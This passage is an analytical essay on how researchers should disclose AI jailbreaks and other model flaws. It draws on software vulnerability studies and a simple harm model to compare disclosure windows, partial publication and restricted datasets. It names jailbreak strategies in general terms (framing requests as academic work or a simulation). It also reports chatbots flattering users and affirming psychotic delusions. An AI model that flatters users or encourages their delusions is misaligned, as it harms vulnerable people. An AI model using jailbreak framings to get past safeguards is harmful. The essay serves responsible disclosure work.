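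Supporters of a fixed window agree that a provider needs time, but don't want the provider to decide how much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the strength of coordinated disclosure in software is that no vendor "can suppress the finding indefinitely". Anthropic favors a fixed window for bugs that Claude finds in other people's software, though it allows itself an exception for "a compelling security-related reason". OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no strict timetable for bugs that OpenAI finds in other companies' software, but describes the circumstances that would justify publishing them.

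People who would keep some flaws secret indefinitely doubt that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the danger. Eric Rescorla made this case for ordinary software in 2004, arguing that finding vulnerabilities hardly improves its quality, so the benefit doesn't outweigh the harm of disclosing them. The argument applies easily to a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, because blocking one makes the model barely safer.

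Biologists also worry about publishing findings that could help someone start an epidemic. Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab calls the open sharing of such findings a tragedy of the commons, in which each researcher publishes freely and everybody shares the risk. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, extended the comparison to AI, where an account of how someone jailbroke a model could itself be hazardous. Lee also saw a drawback to secrecy, which lets companies decide for themselves how much to reveal about the flaws they found, including whether they fixed them.

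### What publication did to software

The best evidence on whether publication speeds up repairs comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, which ran the Bugtraq mailing list, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. Publication multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, a 1% chance of releasing a patch on a particular day would rise to almost 2.5%.

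But when Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the same group's raw records from 2001 to 2003, publicly disclosed flaws appeared to stay unpatched for longer. The plot can't separate the effect of publication from differences in the kinds of flaws that people publish. Researchers may go public mainly when a vendor is slow, or vendors may hear privately about the worst flaws and patch those first. The estimate of two and a half times depends on how well the statistical model corrected for such differences.

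Two members of the group, Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, had earlier modeled the same problem mathematically with Hao Xu in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In the model, a body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to protect the vendor from publication, and the vendor then chooses when to release its patch. Left alone, the vendor takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the damage. The body can improve the outcome by shortening the protected period, but neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is the best policy.

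Jailbreaks probably make this problem worse. The victims of a jailbreak may have no dealings with the provider, so the provider loses even less by being slow. Pressure would then be more valuable than in software, as long as the provider can produce a fix by working harder.

Publication speeds up patches, but it also affects attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) measured this effect with 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that exist only to record attacks. They picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for attempts to exploit them, in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the traffic was recorded, so the researchers could later count the attacks that came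 before publication.

The team estimated the effect of publication by comparing published flaws with flaws that stayed secret over the same period. Publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day, while a patch for a secret flaw added 0.25, probably because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch.

The direction of the publication effect is more reliable than its size. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Almost all of the estimated effect of 0.74 attacks a day comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, each with a standard error about as large as the estimate. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, the effect fell to 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch for a public flaw now appeared to increase attacks. Honeypots also miss attackers who choose a particular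 victim.

The study also gives some support to people who would publish at once. Of the 153 cases in which a flaw came under attack during a recording period, 37 involved flaws that nobody had yet published. Leaving those flaws unpublished didn't protect users from the attackers, and it kept users unaware of the risk.

Two of the study's findings would differ for jailbreaks. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came 40 days later on average because attackers had to write a working exploit, whereas anyone who reads a jailbreak prompt can paste it into a chatbot immediately. On the other hand, the rise in attacks that the study found after secret flaws were patched has no obvious equivalent, because a provider that retrains a classifier publishes no patch.

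### Do defenders gain less in AI?

Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that AI researchers had copied the customs of software security without checking whether they fit. Publication helps whichever side gets more new and usable knowledge from it. Attackers gain little from a method they would have found anyway or lack the skill to use. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the method but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they didn't already know of the danger, an effective fix exists, and they can get it to everybody who needs it.

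Ordinary software does well on this test because programmers can usually write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key could work out the master key to a whole building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour shelter from one.

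Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was closer to flaws in physical locks, which are hard to fix, than to flaws in software. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. No patch can remove that habit, and people would not want to lose it. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

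They were writing about research that people could misuse, such as a better text generator, and a flaw in a deployed model is a different kind of knowledge. For models that providers run themselves, the claim that fixes are harder to make and distribute now holds only for making them. A retrained classifier reaches every user at once and can block a whole class of jailbreaks, but it usually leaves some of the weakness in the model.

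For open-weight models, whose makers can't repair the copies people have downloaded, the old argument still holds almost completely.

A better reason for restraint today is that a private report already gives defenders most of the benefit. Any programmer can write a patch for a public flaw in open-source software, but only Anthropic can retrain the classifiers around Claude, and it could do so after a confidential email about a jailbreak. Publication also puts pressure on the provider, warns users and can help researchers. Peng and colleagues, for example, built their test of rapid defences on jailbreaks from published papers. But publication doesn't guarantee that a provider will act. A jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro also worked on V4-Pro.

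The benefit of secrecy also varies by model. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak is cheap to find for Grok 4.5 but far more expensive for Fable 5. A determined attacker would therefore gain little from one more published Grok 4.5 jailbreak, while publishing a working prompt for Fable 5 would give it to people who could never have found one themselves. The providers with the strongest safeguards therefore have the best case for asking reporters to keep prompts secret. This is awkward for a reporter who wants to use publication to pressure the providers with the weakest safeguards.

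Researchers often justify publication by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could make it at once. They advise a researcher to ask which decision she would want the whole field to adopt. The chance that attackers will discover the flaw independently, however, does belong in the calculation.

### An illustration: 30 days or 90?

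The choice between windows comes down to a trade between two risks, which a simple example can show. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a flaw does one unit of harm a day while it is public and unfixed. While it is secret, it does harm only if someone else has found it. The chance of that by day t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of rediscovery, and this chance is also the expected harm on that day. Adding up the daily harm over a secret period of T days gives

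T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

With a 90-day window, the provider fixes the flaw on day 90 and the reporter publishes then. With a 30-day window, the provider fixes it on day 30 with probability q. If the provider fails, the reporter publishes anyway, and the flaw stays public and unfixed until day 90, which adds 60 units of harm.

| | Slow rediscovery (λ = 0.001) | Fast rediscovery (λ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
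| Chance that someone else has found the flaw by day 30 | 3% | 45% |
| Chance that someone else has found it by day 90 | 9% | 83% |
| Harm with a 90-day window | 3.9 | 48.3 |
| Harm with a 30-day window, fixed on day 30 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| Harm with a 30-day window, fixed on day 90 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| The shorter window does less harm if q exceeds | 0.94 | 0.32 |

If rediscovery is slow, the shorter window saves at most 3.5 units and risks 60, so it is better only when the provider is almost certain to finish in time. If rediscovery is fast, the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days, so the shorter window is better even if the provider has only a one-in-three chance of meeting the deadline. In general, the shorter window is better when the provider's chance of finishing by day 30 is higher than the average chance, between day 30 and day 90, that nobody else has found the flaw.

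Nobody knows the value of λ for jailbreaks because the evidence on rediscovery consists of individual cases. More is known about q. Providers with good classifiers can usually block a reported technique well within a month, so q for that task may be above 0.9. It could be far lower for a redesign that stops the whole class of attacks.

The example makes secrecy look worse than it is because it treats a single rediscovery as being as harmful as full publication. One criminal who keeps a jailbreak to himself does less damage than thousands of people who read it on X. If a rediscovered flaw does only half as much harm as a published one, the threshold with fast rediscovery rises from 0.32 to 0.66. The example also ignores the deadline's effect on the provider. If a 30-day deadline makes the provider assign more engineers, it raises q, and the shorter window looks better than it does in these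 figures.

The same method can compare immediate publication with silence until a fix. Suppose there is no deadline and a provider working in private has the same chance each day of finishing a fix, which takes 90 days on average. If publication multiplies that daily chance by 2.5, as it roughly did for software vendors, the average falls to 36 days. Publishing at once then causes 36 units of harm. Silence until the fix causes 7.4 units if rediscovery is slow and 57.9 if it is fast. The two policies cause equal harm when someone else has about an even chance of finding the flaw within 90 days. Immediate publication is therefore reasonable for flaws that many people are about to find, but bad for flaws that took months of expert work to find.

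### If no fix ever comes

In the illustration, publication does good only by getting the provider to fix the flaw faster, so it has no benefit if no fix will ever come. Publishing on the first day causes one unit of harm every day from then on, while silence causes less each day until someone else finds the flaw. Over an unlimited time, silence prevents 1/λ units of harm, which is 1,000 with slow rediscovery and 50 with fast rediscovery. A reporter who followed this arithmetic would never publish an unfixable flaw.

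The answer changes when people other than the provider can protect themselves. Suppose publication lets users and companies prevent a fifth of the harm, for instance by switching off a risky feature. Publishing then reduces the daily harm as soon as the chance that the flaw is still secret falls below a fifth. This happens after about 80 days with fast rediscovery, but takes almost four and a half years with slow rediscovery. If publication lets them prevent four-fifths of the harm, it takes 11 days with fast rediscovery and 223 days with slow rediscovery.

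Businesses that learn of a prompt injection flaw in an email assistant can restrict what the assistant does without waiting for the provider. At the other extreme, if a jailbreak gets a model to give advice on nerve agents, the people in danger can't do anything useful with the news.

Few hosted models run for four and a half years, so "never fixed" often means "not fixed before the provider retires the model". Retiring a model removes the danger from that model, but its successor may still be vulnerable, as the DeepSeek case shows. A reporter who decides to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret should therefore set a date to reconsider, and test the method on the provider's next model before then. Copies of an open-weight model have no retirement date, so what matters most is how quickly others would rediscover the flaw and how much a warning would help.

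### Publishing less than everything

A reporter can announce that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want policymakers to learn of jailbreaks this way, along with users and the public when it is safe. A government deciding how to regulate a model, or a hospital deciding whether to buy access to it, mostly needs to know that the safeguards failed, how badly and for how long.

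An announcement still helps attackers a little, because they learn from it that a search will succeed. In the illustration with slow rediscovery, suppose the reporter announces an unfixed flaw on day 30 without the method, and this makes other people ten times as likely to find it on any given day. Total harm by day 90 is then 16.7 units, compared with 60.4 after full publication. The short window is now worthwhile if q exceeds 0.79 instead of 0.94. The factor of ten is a guess, and for some software bugs a vague hint has proved nearly as useful as a description. A reporter can limit the hint by omitting the type of technique and the topic on which it worked.

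Researchers can also publish their results and methods but hold back the prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the general strategies that worked, such as presenting a request as academic work or as part of a simulation. Its author judged that the exact wording would help attackers and add little for researchers, and offers it on request to people who want to repeat the test. The public version also omits the descriptions of two of the harmful goals, and only verified AI safety researchers can ask for summaries.

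The author didn't notify any provider before publication, because the strategies were already widely known and involved no new technical vulnerability. That is a fair reason not to wait 90 days, but it doesn't justify failing to email the providers. A provider may know that academic framing sometimes works and still lack the particular prompts that got past its current classifier, which it would use as training examples. Withholding those prompts from the provider as well as the public gives up the main benefit of a private report.

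Researchers can also prepare two versions of the evidence. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of 41 ways language models can be misled, keeps the details that trigger the behaviour out of the public set and reserves a restricted set for reviewers and affected providers. Reviewers can then verify the results and providers can repair their models, while ordinary readers can still read the argument. The restricted set could be labelled TLP:AMBER+STRICT and the public set TLP:CLEAR.

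Restricted sets need somebody to decide who qualifies. A lone author has to judge from an email whether a stranger is a researcher, and may refuse an honest student from an unfamiliar university while accepting someone who lies convincingly. Lee proposed giving this job to a central body, which would also receive companies' test results, with a log of what they did about each problem, and decide how to publish the findings. Restrictions also tend to be temporary. The Grover team first gave its largest model only to researchers who asked by email, then released it to everyone several months later.

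Shevlane and Dafoe suggest publishing a defence alongside the flaw, which might help disclosure do more good than harm. However, they also note that when the Grover team used its detector to filter out the fake articles it could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them. Someone who downloads a published classifier can do the same with jailbreaks, by testing thousands of prompts against it in private and sending the provider's model only those it doesn't flag. Training examples are somewhat safer to share, and a provider can keep the finished classifier private.

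### Flaws that need no attacker

A chatbot that flatters its users or encourages their delusions harms people who don't know about the flaw, starting on the day of its release. The case for secrecy doesn't fit such a flaw, because it depends on harm beginning when a malicious person learns of the flaw. In the illustration, the harm is one unit a day whether or not the reporter publishes, so waiting to publish doesn't reduce it. If the provider has no chance of fixing the flaw in the first month, the total harm is 90 units with either a 30-day or a 90-day window, and any chance of an earlier fix makes the shorter window better.

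MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026) describes a study of this kind published in *JAMA Psychiatry*. Ragy Girgis, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues at Columbia University wrote 79 prompts based on an interview that clinicians use to assess the risk of psychosis. They gave the prompts to three versions of ChatGPT, and clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. When told that a "cosmic council" had appointed the user, ChatGPT called this "profound" and a "weighty calling". The team concluded that none of the versions could reliably give appropriate responses to psychotic content.

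An attacker can do little with this finding, but a psychiatrist can ask patients whether they talk to a chatbot, and a family can watch for trouble or choose another product. Publication also lets other clinicians check the ratings, which matters because reasonable people may disagree about what a good answer would be.

Tying the deadline to a fix would also work badly here, because it may be unclear what the fix is. Jutla blames a design that invites people to treat software as a friend, and wants chatbots to handle specific tasks instead of personal problems. OpenAI could reject that change on product design grounds, and a reporter who had agreed to wait for a fix might wait for years.

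Shevlane and Dafoe briefly considered unintended harms, such as those from a text generator prone to offensive output, and suggested that researchers might delay publication until they had corrected the technology. That advice makes sense when publication means releasing the model, since nobody can use it until then. When millions of people already use the model, delaying the report only keeps them from learning about the flaw.

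Researchers still have reasons to contact the provider first. The provider may point out that they tested an old version, or it may prepare help for users who will be upset by the news. A few days is usually enough, and the publication date shouldn't depend on the reply. Some details also deserve the same care as a jailbreak. If a particular phrase gets a chatbot to explain methods of suicide, the public should hear that the safeguard fails, but publishing the phrase itself would endanger vulnerable readers.

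Transluce similarly treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities but judges flattery and poor mental-health responses case by case. The distinction depends on who can act on the information. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice is useful to a small number of dangerous people, potential victims can't protect themselves by reading about it, and a single successful use could do more damage than years of flattery. Only the provider can fix it, so the provider should get the prompts, and the public doesn't need them even after the fix.

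If the provider ignores the report, the case for going public is stronger, but still not strong enough to justify posting the prompts. The researcher can send the full report to a government testing institute or a coordinator, and tell the public which company has ignored a report of a dangerous jailbreak and for how long.
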